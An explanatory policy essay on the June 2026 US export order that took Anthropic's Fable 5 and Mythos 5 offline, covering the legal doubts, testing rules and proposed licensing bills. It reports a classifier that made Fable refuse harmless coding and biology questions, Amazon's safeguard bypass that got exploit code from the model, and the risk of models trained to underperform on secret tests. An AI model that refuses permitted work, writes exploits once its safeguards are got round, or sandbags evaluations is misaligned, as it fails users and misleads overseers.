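The state's first attempt at rationing began with a report from Amazon, a Glasswing partner and a large investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Hellard, in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, reports that Amazon told Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is said to have raised wider concerns about frontier models with US officials.

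On 12 June, three days after Fable's release, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but not lawful permanent residents. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

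The order banning foreign users took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that a sales or coding tool might be sending foreign employees' requests to Fable automatically. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

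Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no technical evidence. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had described only a narrow bypass, and only verbally. The company later gave the same exploit task to eight other models, and all succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest in its range, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

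Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government has published nothing to contradict it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government makes its own risk assessments and pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers judged Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the company improved them. Officials may have had stronger evidence than Amazon's report, but Kessler did not describe any.

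### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on the deemed export rule to block access by foreigners inside the United States. The rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export to the country where that colleague most recently became a citizen or permanent resident.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has often sent such letters to firms selling chip technology to China, but never one this broad. Some observers wondered whether officials had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

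The letter relied on two powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it demand a licence where foreign military intelligence might obtain a controlled item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worry, but finds several parts of the order without precedent. The main legal doubts are these:

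- The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including Canadians and Germans.
- A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer and never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that as a release.
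- In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department itself advised that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let it regulate remote access, which would hardly be necessary if it already could.
- Congress requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology. In Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that the letter did not need one.

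The government's best reply is that selling access to a model may gradually give the technology away, because a user who asks it enough questions can train a rival on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this practice, called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Distillation would in any case be a better reason to limit customers who send huge numbers of questions than to impose a ban over one bypass of the filters.

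Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026) but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). No court settled the matter, so the government can use the same argument again.

### How the order ended

Mythos 5, the restricted model, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use it, and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Officials could read a list of the approved organisations, but no one could compile such a list for Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic had chosen its own partners in April, but for now it needed Lutnick's approval.

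The US withdrew its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic announced the change that day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required". Lutnick also confirmed the change on X (Bove, 2026). Public access to Fable resumed on 1 July.

Anthropic had committed in return to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release future ones. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

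Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Some users complained that Fable now refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and more than 100 cybersecurity researchers had objected that the ban was hampering defensive work.

### Voluntary testing under the executive order

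Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order that was supposed to avoid compulsion. An analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that he rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it.

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure for models with advanced hacking abilities:

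1. The government develops classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
3. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. Under Mark Zuckerberg's proposal, officials would receive unfinished models and could start the same work earlier. The order also rules out using this procedure as a basis for mandatory licensing and gives companies no rights enforceable in court.

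Kessler's testimony made the scheme sound less voluntary. According to S&P Global, he told the House committee that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that ignore the order's procedure, and that companies now know this. On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners after showing it to the government. It had given officials the partners' names and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. The wider release followed in July. A company in OpenAI's position had little reason to refuse after watching a competitor lose its main product.

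CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had seen it while open-source developers mostly had not, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published. Keeping the test questions secret can be justified, because developers could train a model to do badly on them and attackers could learn from them. Hiding the procedure from companies that are supposed to follow it is much harder to justify.

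### What a reactor owner can expect

Nuclear licensing is one standard for judging these arrangements. The president appoints the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with the Senate's approval. A company that wants to run a reactor submits a safety analysis, and the commission's staff publish their assessment of it. People the plant would affect can request a hearing, and a federal appeals court can review the licensing decision.

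| Decision | Who decides | On what evidence | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licence | Five commissioners | The applicant's safety analysis and a largely public staff review | A hearing, then a federal appeals court |
| Access to Mythos | Anthropic | The applicant's identity, work and security | No special right of appeal |
| Export order of June 2026 | The commerce secretary | A reported bypass and unpublished government assessments | A lawsuit on limited grounds |
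| Testing under the executive order | The director of the National Security Agency | Classified tests of hacking ability | None under the order |

Congress limited the grounds for a lawsuit by exempting most decisions under the 2018 export law from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. Judges can still consider whether an official exceeded their legal authority or violated the Constitution. Nuclear export rules impose more checks than Lutnick faced. Before the energy secretary authorises a company to share reactor technology abroad, the State Department must agree, and the secretary must consult the Defense and Commerce departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

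Nuclear regulators can also act quickly. On 31 March 1987 the commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down immediately after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The reactors stayed off for about two years. But the commission gave its reasons publicly, and the owner could ask for a hearing. Lutnick's order would have been much easier to defend if he had given his reasons publicly and allowed requests for a hearing.

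Copying the whole reactor procedure would be a mistake, however. The commission took nearly four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. That delay is tolerable for a reactor that will run for decades, but a frontier model would be obsolete by the time it was licensed. The evidence is also weaker for AI, because testers can report only the ways around a model's safeguards that they have found so far, whereas engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave if a pump fails. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but Anthropic still expects someone to find one eventually.

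### Proposals for a permanent system

Anthropic objected to how the government had blocked Fable but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It wants Congress to create a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that a narrow bypass of a model's safeguards should not be enough to justify a recall, because every developer's safeguards have such bypasses and recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases.

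After the shutdown it began drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for deciding how serious a bypass is. Developers would score each one on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond tools that already exist?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question, since other models could do the same work. That question makes sense for a single bypass, but it shares a weakness with the standard Reflection AI applied to Beam, because existing tools keep getting more dangerous. The scale also grades only bypasses, so a law would still have to settle how capable a model must be before the government may block its release.

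Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill in 2025 that would require developers to submit their most powerful models for testing before release. The Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, would run the tests, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The FRONTIER Act takes a different route. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion operations a second, would need about a month:

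*10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days*

According to the think tank FAI, the July bill would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and federal rules would take precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures. A new under secretary of commerce would run the system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the commerce secretary would appoint this person without the Senate confirmation that every other under secretary in the department needs, so Howard Lutnick, as secretary, could have chosen the regulator himself.

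Trahan has since revised the bill, and two rivals have appeared. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

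| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for harm that models do to third parties without their developers intending it, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

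The MONITOR Act comes closest to a reactor licence, since a developer would need permission first. The FRONTIER Act is more like the power to shut down a running plant. Both would put the regulator in a department led by a secretary whom the president can fire, so a developer in political trouble would have less protection than a reactor owner regulated by an independent commission. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Open-weight models are only about three months behind in general ability, so anyone could probably download a model as capable as today's best long before then.

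### Chinese models in American companies

These controls apply to American developers, but their customers can use Chinese models instead. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American businesses that use Chinese open-weight models. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, summarised it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The chairs found that both start-ups and large companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. They considered the trend a security risk and warned that companies would need years to remove the models later.

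Lutnick could make Anthropic withdraw Fable with one letter, but he could not have withdrawn a Chinese model that people had already downloaded. Foreign companies that lost access to Fable in June learned that an American official could cut them off without notice, which gives them a good reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that governments also now have more reason to build their own models or find less restrictive suppliers.

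The delay from American rationing has also been short. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Five months later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in the British tests.

The committee chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models as an alternative. The ban would reduce the government's exposure, but criminals would ignore it. Building up American open-weight models conflicts with rationing, because one good enough to replace Kimi would also be available to the hackers Anthropic and OpenAI try to screen out.
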